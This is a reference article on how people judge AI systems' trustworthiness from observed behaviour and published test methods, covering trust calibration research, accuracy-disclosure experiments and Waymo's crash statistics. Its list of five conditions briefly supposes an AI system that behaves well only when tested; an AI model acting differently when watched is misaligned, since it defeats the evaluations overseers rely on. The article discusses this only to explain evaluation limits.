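# Observed behaviour and published test methods as grounds for trusting AI systems

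## Trust, reliability and the two kinds of evidence

Few people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system can inspect how it produces its output, so they mostly rely on two kinds of evidence to decide how far to trust it. The first is behavioural observation, which means recording what a system does, in tests or in use, without relying on knowledge of its internal workings. A track record consists of observations of real use collected over time, with the amount of use stated. The second kind is disclosed methodology, a published account of how a developer or an outside evaluator tested the system, detailed enough for others to judge or repeat the test.

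Researchers were studying how people come to rely on machines before today's AI existed. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other, and researchers have since studied pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Much of the vocabulary used to discuss trust in AI comes from that work.

### Trust and trustworthiness

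Trust is the willingness to rely on a system in a situation where its failure would do harm. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who can trust an AI credit score only because a wrong score might lead to a default and the officer knows this. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for a stated task, whether or not anyone trusts it with that task. However, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, call trustworthiness a contested concept, since some scholars use the word for an attribute of the system and others for a user's perception of that attribute.

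Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's real reliability. The standard review, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their potential benefits.

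Calibration in this sense means that a user's level of trust matches the system's level of capability, but trust can be right in general and wrong in detail. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between degrees of capability, and "specificity" for how closely it follows particular functions and moments. Trust has low functional specificity if a user accepts a chatbot's legal citations because they found it reliable at translation. It has low temporal specificity if it stays the same while the system changes from month to month.

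Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Annette Baier held that people who merely rely on someone are disappointed when things go wrong, whereas people who trust someone can be betrayed, and it is hard to see how a navigation system could betray anyone. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) develops the objection. Ryan accepts that AI satisfies the "rational" account, which treats trust as prediction, because people can have confidence in a system, the system can be competent, and they are vulnerable to what it does. But an AI system feels no goodwill towards its users and nobody can hold it responsible, so on the other leading accounts it cannot be trusted. Ryan argues that people can only rely on AI, and that the language of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the responsibility of those who build and use it.

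According to Ryan, Mark Coeckelbergh replies that artefacts can attract a "quasi trust" because they appear to users as social others. Ryan rejects this reply and considers such trust misplaced. For questions of evidence, a less ambitious reply seems sufficient. Replacing "trust" with "reliance" does not solve the problem, since a crew that merely relies on a faulty navigation system still runs aground. Ryan's worry about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the makers' intentions, and both kinds of evidence reveal little about those.

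### What the evidence can reach

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three categories. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability and predictability. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

Behavioural observation is mainly evidence of performance. Disclosed methodology comes closest to process, but the fit is loose because Lee and See use "process" to mean how the machine works, while a test report describes how it was tested. A good report does state which tasks the system faced, with what tools and under what instructions, which helps a reader judge whether the system worked in a way that would carry over to another setting. Neither kind of evidence shows purpose directly. A product can have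 a high score and a candid test report even if its maker designed it to hold users' attention for as long as possible. Lee and See point out that people guess at process from performance and at purpose from process. They also cite findings that trust resting on only one basis can be fragile, which is a reason to be careful with trust that rests only on a good run of results.

Jacovi and Miller's paper makes a related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. A patient has a similar kind of trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple model is not enough, because seeing its reasoning doesn't help a layperson who has no idea what sound reasoning in the field looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when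 a patient trusts a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with demanding examinations.

Most users of a large AI model can have only extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and Miller describe as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. Similarly, a patient who trusts a doctor because of the doctor's record of diagnoses relies on whoever counted them, and on the counted cases being like the patient's own. For such trust to be justified, the system must be fit for the task, and the evaluation must be one that an unfit system would fail. If an unfit system could also have passed, passing is no evidence of fitness, even if the system happens to be fit.

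The same paper proposes a way to test whether people's trust in a system comes from its quality. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, secretly make it worse or better, and measure trust again. If trust doesn't change, it did not come from the system's quality and may have come from something else, such as an attractive interface. Experiments that vary a system's accuracy and record how users respond follow a similar logic.

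Evaluations draw on expert opinion, data from real use or prepared test sets, and Jacovi and Miller describe a trade-off between the last two. Data from real use is realistic, but nobody controls which cases it includes. People who build a test set choose its cases and can aim them at one particular promise, such as equal treatment of people of different races, but those cases then differ from what the system will meet after release.

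### Five conditions

Past behaviour is evidence about future behaviour only under certain conditions. The list that follows is this reference's own analysis.

1. *Same system.* The system in use is the one that earned the record. Old reviews of a restaurant are worth little once the chef has left.
2. *Similar circumstances.* The record comes from conditions like those ahead. Twenty years of safe driving in a dry country are weak evidence about driving on ice.
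3. *Enough observations.* The record is long enough for failures of the relevant frequency to turn up. Three punctual trains do not make a punctual line.
4. *Complete reporting.* The record includes the failures. A gambler who mentions only the wins gives friends a false idea of the odds.
5. *Behaviour that does not depend on being tested.* The system acts the same way when nobody is examining it. Plenty of motorists brake for the speed camera and accelerate after it.

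The first two conditions overlap with assumptions that Jacovi and Miller attach to any evaluation by data, namely that the data represent the cases that matter and that the underlying situation does not shift much over time. They add that the measure must capture the promise at stake. This is a question about what the test measures, and it arises even when all five conditions hold. Their account helps less with the fifth condition, because they define a trustworthy system as one capable of keeping to what people expect of it, and a system that behaves well only when tested has demonstrated that capability.

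The American Patriot missile battery is an example of a record carried over to the wrong circumstances. According to Razin and Alexander's *Developing AI Trust* (2024), the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 Iraq war. In the same campaign it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The tests before the war had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war involved tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Operators had time to look at the tracks and call off both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Razin and Alexander list confidence from earlier successes as one of many contributing factors. Those successes were evidence of how the battery performed against missiles, but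 they did not show how it would treat friendly aircraft.

### What disclosure adds

A user who watches a system from the outside can seldom tell whether any of the five conditions holds. The developer may have replaced the model overnight, and the user does not see other people's failures. Disclosure helps because it lets others check. A report can address the five conditions, in order, by giving the exact version tested, the tasks and settings, the number of trials, a full list of the runs (including abandoned ones), and an account of whether the system could recognise the test.

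Transparency helps people judge a system only if somebody reads the published information critically. Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that greater transparency automatically increases trust. A transparent account of a poor system ought to lower trust, and in some studies openness has lowered trust even in trustworthy systems. They also cite research in which the appearance of transparency alone reassured users, whether or not the system was actually transparent, so a long technical report can raise trust among people who never read it.

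The programme for making developers' statements checkable goes back to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with 59 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes. They started from the weakness of the ethics principles that companies had been publishing, which were not binding and which outsiders could not easily compare with conduct. Air passengers, they observed, do not trust a manufacturer because of its publicity about safety; they trust the technologies, laws and institutions around it. The report asked for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and argument can bear, and made ten recommendations for supporting them. A shorter version for *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), by Avin, Belfield and colleagues, updated the proposals. Together with neighbouring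 work, the two papers yield a list of mechanisms that recur in later debate:

- Usage records, or audit trails, preserve how a developer built a system and what the system did in operation, so that an outsider can reconstruct events afterwards.
- Incident reports pool failures across companies, each of which has a reason to keep quiet for as long as it cannot count on its competitors to speak up.
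- Standard test reports present a model's characteristics in a common format, as the earlier model cards did and as the system cards that developers publish with new models do now.
- Outside audits give an auditor restricted information, and the auditor then vouches for the developer's claims or publishes the information in aggregated form; evaluators who work inside an AI company are a recent variant.
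- Certification, which is not among the ten recommendations of 2020, has a recognised body attest that a product meets a written standard.
- Continuous monitoring extends the checking into daily operation, for instance by comparing a system's logs with a formal description of what it ought to do.

Most of these measures address a particular weakness in the evidence. Incident reports are meant to make up for incomplete reporting, and monitoring detects changes in a system since it was tested. Each measure also depends on certain conditions. Avin and colleagues write that an audit adds to trust only if people trust the auditor and failing the audit has real consequences. Their proposals mostly leave out developers' motives, so purpose remains as hard to verify as before.

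Continuous monitoring is the least settled of the six. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a retailer's refund department that has a few exact rules. For example, no employee may decide their own claim, and the department may replace the person handling a claim at most once. An observer with the logs can spot a breach as it happens. The proposal is supported only by this worked example and has had no field trial. It also requires a complete description of intended behaviour, which a refund department can write but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot probably cannot.

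### How practitioners establish trust

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what organisations do in the meantime. In March and April, the researchers interviewed eighteen senior practitioners who work with generative AI (systems that produce text or code) in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and government. The interviewees largely agreed on what a trustworthy system is: it does what it should, does so consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed on how to establish that a system is trustworthy, and the researchers distinguish four approaches. The researchers chose the sample for variety, partly through their own professional networks, so the study indicates the range of approaches but not how common each one is.

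Operational trust is based on measured outcomes. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines pointed out that his customers had relied for decades on optimisation programs whose workings they could not inspect, and had judged them by results. Such behavioural observation works where feedback arrives quickly, but works poorly where failures go unnoticed or a single failure would be catastrophic.

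Engineers base their trust on staged tests, quality gates and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles described engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. The vehicle, worth $5 million, went astray in a test environment and triggered its emergency stop. In the terms used above, the engineers had relied on the record of a different system. A software architect for driver-assistance systems works towards a failure rate of one in 100 million hours, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving for a single vehicle. Nobody can establish such a rate by watching one car, so he also needs an argument from method. He said that the methods do not yet exist, and that "we don't have trustworthiness at all" outside very limited uses.

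Under statistical trust, an organisation accepts that outputs vary, sets a margin of error and watches for drift away from it. An architect of defence surveillance systems argued for this approach but conceded that his customers struggle to say what margin they would accept. Under containment-based trust, an organisation assumes that the model deserves no trust. The head of a national digital platform never gives the model citizens' raw personal data, so the model cannot leak it.

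Bosch and colleagues found that organisations often combine these approaches across different parts of their systems. Containment is expensive because it requires duplicate models and separate data stores. It reduces how much people need to know about the model, but they still need evidence that the barriers around it hold.

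## The speed-dating experiments: how people weigh a stated accuracy against an observed one

A new user of an AI system often has only one figure, the accuracy its developer measured in testing. With use, they also form an impression of how often the system is right. The two can disagree because the developer's test cases may differ from the user's. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three randomised experiments on how laypeople weigh a system's stated accuracy against the accuracy they observe. They registered their hypotheses and main measures before each experiment, so they could not choose the measures afterwards to suit the results.

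### The first experiment

The researchers recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of forty real speed dates, participants guessed whether one of the two people would want a second date. They based their guess on basic facts about both people, what that person looked for in a partner, and how that person had rated the other on qualities such as sincerity and ambition. After each guess, they saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

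The researchers told one group nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95% of the time in a large earlier test. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on 500 speed daters whose data had not been used in training. The four models made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the stated number alone. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's for the first twenty dates. The model's score was always 80%. To see whether money mattered, the researchers also paid some participants ten cents for each correct final answer, on top of a flat fee of $1.50.

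The experiments measured trust in three ways. The agreement fraction is the share of all dates on which the participant's final answer matched the model's. Because people can agree with a model simply by having had the same idea, the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer. Someone who disagrees with the model on eight dates out of twenty and switches on two of them has a switch fraction of 0.25 and an agreement fraction of 0.7. Participants also rated their trust from one to ten at the end. All three measures record how much people trusted the model, not whether they were right to, so following a wrong prediction also counts as trust.

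The stated accuracy affected all three measures before and after the feedback screen. The table gives the effect sizes as eta squared, the share of the variation among participants that is associated with the stated accuracy.

| Measure of trust | Before the feedback screen | After the feedback screen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

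The stated accuracy accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in switching, and a single screen of feedback reduced that to between 1 and 2%. Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60% or 70%, or had been given no figure. Afterwards, no two groups differed significantly in agreement, and only five pairs of groups differed in switching. The bonus made no detectable difference at any point.

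### Better and worse than stated

In the first experiment, the model's observed accuracy was 80%, which lies between the stated figures, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model does very well or very badly. In the second, with 757 new participants, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 100% or 55% of the first twenty dates right. People who saw a perfect score still relied on the model more if they had read the higher stated figure, but among those who saw 55%, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect.

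The third experiment suggests that a stated accuracy may slightly influence users even after they have watched the system do badly. Its 1,042 participants read an accuracy of 50 or 90% and saw the model score 55, 80 or 100%. Everyone then received the same predictions for the second half, which allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of observed accuracy. That effect was significant at both levels of stated accuracy, and clearest in switching. The stated accuracy also had an effect, even on people who had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment was too small to detect this effect, and that the wider gap between 50 and 90% made it visible.

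*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) gives a better idea of the relative size of the two effects. Rechkemmer and Yin repeated the task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. Once participants had seen the feedback, an observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% increased switching by 0.75 standard deviations, while a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% increased it by 0.19. The gap in observed accuracy was larger (40 points against 30), but not by enough to explain a fourfold difference. People thought a prediction was more likely to be right when the model gave it a high confidence score, but after the feedback they were no more likely to follow it.

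Whether people should give so much weight to twenty cases depends on whether the forty dates resembled the 500 test cases, which the participants could not know. If they did, the stated accuracy was the better guide because it rested on far more observations; otherwise, recent experience deserved more weight. Yin and colleagues recognise both possibilities and warn that a few bad early results could put people off an accurate model.

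### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, participants' agreement with the model rose from the first half to the second in all ten groups, including those who had read that the model was 90 or 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80%. These participants had just learned that the model was doing worse than advertised, so the rise is hard to explain if people were checking the stated accuracy against the observed one.

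A better explanation is that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model in the first half. The most informative participants are those who beat the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy. Seventy-five participants without a bonus had read that the model was 60% accurate and scored between 60 and 80% themselves, and their switch fraction rose by 0.15. If they had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less.

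The second experiment produced an exception. Some participants read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves, yet did not come to rely on it more. Perhaps the model's shortfall against its stated accuracy offset the effect of seeing it outperform them. The whole analysis was exploratory, and some subgroups had only about fifteen members, so its findings are better treated as hypotheses than as results.

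If people do use this rule, it helps them decide whose answer to take, but it does little to show whether the system is fit for the task. In the first half, Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right 53.6% of the time before they saw the model's predictions, so a model hardly better than a coin toss would have passed the comparison.

The participants were laypeople in a single short session who could gain at most $4 from good predictions. Yin and colleagues caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions might respond differently. A ten-cent bonus had no effect, but this is weak evidence about situations in which a failure would do real harm.

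### What a percentage conveys

People may also misread the stated number. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the reviews were fake, and people working alone were right 51.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people saw a model's verdict beside each review, and to 74.6% when they were also told, correctly, that the model was about 87% accurate.

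The researchers then gave other groups false accuracy figures of 70, 60 and 50% while leaving the model's verdicts unchanged. Reliance fell only a little as the figure fell. Even people who read that the model was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on this task, followed it more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers added a few words explaining that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", reliance dropped by about 10%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had seen no figure.

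One explanation is that people treat a percentage as a credential, and it means little to them until they picture the failures. Lai and Tan also found that highlighting random words in the reviews raised reliance, which fits the earlier observation that the appearance of transparency can reassure people by itself. But in the speed-dating experiments, people who read that the model was 60% accurate behaved much like people who were given no figure, so a low figure does not raise reliance in every setting. People in the hotel experiment also misread the figure more than they were harmed by it, since the model was right 87% of the time and those who followed it did better.

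### Errors, successes and which errors

Participants in the first speed-dating experiment saw a summary of the results but did not learn whether any particular prediction was right. Users of real systems seldom get such a summary. They see individual mistakes, and several studies indicate that mistakes affect trust more than successes do.

Yin and colleagues summarise the best-known result, from 2015, in which Berkeley Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people stopped trusting an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even when it outperformed human forecasters. This pattern is known as algorithm aversion. A later study by the same group found people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Kun Yu and co-authors had people work with an automated quality monitor on a simulated production line. Users' trust settled at a level that tracked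 the monitor's accuracy, but failures affected trust more than successes did. According to Rechkemmer and Yin, the same line of work found that a run of correct decisions does not fully restore the trust lost through an equal number of wrong ones.

Giving more weight to errors can be rational. Suppose a user is unsure whether a system is right 95% of the time or 70%. A correct answer favours the higher figure by only 95 to 70, while a wrong answer favours the lower one by 30 to 5, so it takes about six correct answers to offset one error. Algorithm aversion is a mistake because it led people to abandon a forecaster that was better than the alternative. It also isn't universal. Jennifer Logg and colleagues, also cited by Yin and colleagues, found that people gave more weight to a prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

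In the speed-dating experiment, trust rose after the model got four of twenty dates wrong, possibly because of how the feedback was presented. Participants saw the model's score of 80% beside their own lower score, but never saw the four errors individually.

How accurate a system seems also depends on which cases it gets wrong. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, had 225 people watch invented classifiers sort sentences about what shoppers wanted from a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were equally accurate, at 73%, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones and the third on ambiguous ones that could have belonged to either product. People rated the classifier that got easy sentences wrong as the least accurate and the one that got ambiguous sentences wrong as the most accurate. Even a flawless classifier seemed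 less accurate when some of the sentences were ambiguous. A system whose mistakes are hard to spot will therefore seem better than it is to users who judge it by watching it work.

### From one task to many

One accuracy figure roughly describes a model that only predicts second dates. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do more things than any user can try, so people have to generalise from the few answers they have checked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

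For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives them no reason to revise their view of how well a model does arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model on the survey responses to predict when people would revise an estimate. Here too, a revision was more likely after a wrong answer (a predicted chance of 0.46) than after a right one (0.32). People seem to reason that a model that fails an easy question will also fail a hard one, but that success on the easy question proves little.

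This reasoning can go wrong with language models, because their abilities do not always go together as a person's would. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. A more capable model can even give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but they give the second all their mathematics and so get more wrong answers.

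The researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched what a model could do. If *b* is the believed probability of a correct answer, a question the model gets right scores *b*, and one it gets wrong scores *α*(1 − *b*), where *α* sets how heavily mistakes count. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models tested, had the best score, at 0.569. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the best, at 0.392.

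The reversal is interesting, but the evidence for it is weak because the gap is small, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs came from the trained predictor, not directly from people. The same figures support a firmer conclusion, that people would have given a model about a 60% chance of success on questions it would fail. At the 99% threshold, the score consists almost entirely of people's doubt about questions the model gets wrong, and it was just under 0.4 for all eight models.

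Language models also explain their answers, so users can judge the answers by the explanations too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. To measure how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The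 researchers had picked questions on which the models were often unsure, so people might overestimate the models less in everyday use.

In a second experiment the researchers varied the length and tone of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase about how sure it was. The phrases shifted people's confidence in the right direction, with "I am not sure" lowering it. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth, though their own answers did not improve.

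The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Matching a model's wording to its confidence also helps only if that confidence matches its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested newer commercial models in a preregistered study and found that their confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who relies on such a model's stated confidence will tend to trust it too much on hard questions, where help matters most.

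### Repeated use and fuller reports

Yin and colleagues left open how long people take to notice that a system is less accurate than its developer stated. Two works from 2026 deal with trust that develops over many interactions, though neither is a controlled experiment on users.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which trusting a system means checking it less often. Developers choose whether to offer a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users choose whether to adopt the product and how often to check it, and each check lowers their payoff. One type of user checks every round until the product has been safe for a set number of rounds, then checks only occasionally. Over 100 rounds, a user who checks the first ten and then one in ten of the rest makes about 19 checks instead of 100.

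Checking seems wasteful as long as every product is safe. Users who never check then do best and others copy them, so customers who would have dropped an unsafe product become rare. Widely used safe systems persist in the model only if the penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do now and then. The model assumes that one check exposes an unsafe product. Few chatbot users have such a check, so the model probably understates how hard their task is.

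*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot designed to keep users' trust calibrated while they use it. The chatbot estimates how far the user trusts it, mainly from whether the user adopts its suggestions, and estimates its own trustworthiness from evidence that a human observer enters. When the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, it shows a warning and changes how it responds. The researchers logged 144 steps over fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and law. In all six cases in which the chatbot corrected an answer for an over-trusting user, the gap between the estimates narrowed, although the design had prescribed explanations for such users instead. The researchers also found that the chatbot's estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, not from evidence about the task at hand, so it had the same weakness as a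 stated accuracy. The sessions tested how the prototype behaved and cannot show that it improves anyone's judgement.

A full test report would give users more information than a single figure. Yin and colleagues propose adding a summary of the data on which a model was trained and tested, so that users can judge where its stated accuracy is likely to hold. None of the experiments described here gave participants such a report. The closest is a 2018 working paper by Ryan Kennedy and co-authors, which Yin and colleagues summarise. Participants chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, using several listed facts about each. They paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, which they needed to know to judge whether the stated accuracy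 applied.

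## Waymo's driving record: what a long run of observed behaviour can prove

The participants in the speed-dating experiments judged a model on twenty cases. Few AI systems have a record as long or as well documented as the driverless taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and anyone can download the crash data. This record meets the third of the five conditions, that there be enough observations, better than almost any other record does. But how many observations are enough depends on how rare the failure is.

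### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and statisticians usually set the cutoff at the value of *p* where it reaches 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the cutoff is about 3/*n*.

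Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. A thousand flawless deliveries therefore rule out a failure rate above about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The approximation is inaccurate for very short records, but the exact formula still works. After three punctual trains, it gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of trains that run late.

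*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a run this clean would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The distance grows quickly if the fleet has some failures, or if the aim is to show that it is better than human drivers.

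| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

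The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For a fleet whose death rate is only 5% lower, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo said in an earlier update that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, a rate that would cover the same distance in about 16 months. But that fleet is already carrying paying passengers, so its mileage comes too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

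### Even odds

A bound on the failure rate is not enough to predict how long a run without failures will continue. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addresses that question for software such as aircraft controls, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Their answer is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence comes in. Let failures arrive at random at a constant rate *λ*, so that the chance of surviving for a time *t* is *e*^(−*λt*). An observer who knows almost nothing beforehand gives every value of *λ* the same weight. After a failure-free period *t*₀, high values have become implausible, and the weight on each *λ* is proportional to *e*^(−*λt*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives a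 simple result:

P(no failure during a further *t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. Establishing even odds for a billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

For driving, 275 million miles without a death would give only even odds of another 275 million without one. A 95% chance would cover only the next 14.5 million miles or so, one nineteenth of the record. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. This is consistent with the rule of three. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet may be no worse than people and still be likely to have a fatal crash before long.

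### Shortening the test

An observer who already has good reason to think a system reliable needs less testing. Littlewood and Strigini's general formula has two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, which represent prior belief roughly as though the observer had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours:

P(no failure during a further *t*) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

If *b* is much larger than *t*₀, the test hardly changes the answer. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a program to have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer then has to believe before the test starts that the program has roughly those odds. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify so strong a belief about software, because the usual evidence, such as a developer's good methods or earlier successes, supports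 only modest claims.

In a later approach, conservative Bayesian inference, the observer states only the prior beliefs they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, rather than a full set. Infinitely many full sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test. In an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this reduces the distance a fleet must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

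This saving in miles disappears once deaths occur. The same paper considers a fleet with 43 deaths, about the number expected over 5 billion miles if its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. The conservative method then needs ten to twenty times as many miles as the other methods to support the same claim. The method is a good way to use prior evidence about a system that never fails during the test, but any sizeable car fleet will eventually have a death.

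All the calculations so far treat each mile as an independent trial, but ten thousand trips through one quiet junction are not ten thousand independent trials of a car's ability to drive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how the calculations change when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent. In its driving example, it takes more subsequent driving to outweigh consecutive failures than the same number spread out.

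Waymo's prior evidence about deaths comes from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make, because the reconstructed crashes involved only human drivers.

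### The record to June 2026

Waymo's safety page covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the fleet's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because it is based on billions of miles.

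| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the first of two peer-reviewed comparisons in 2024, when the fleet had driven 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, reports that they found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The fleet has since driven almost forty times as far, and the figure is 82%. An early estimate that holds up over so much later driving deserves more confidence than one calculated only after all the driving was done.

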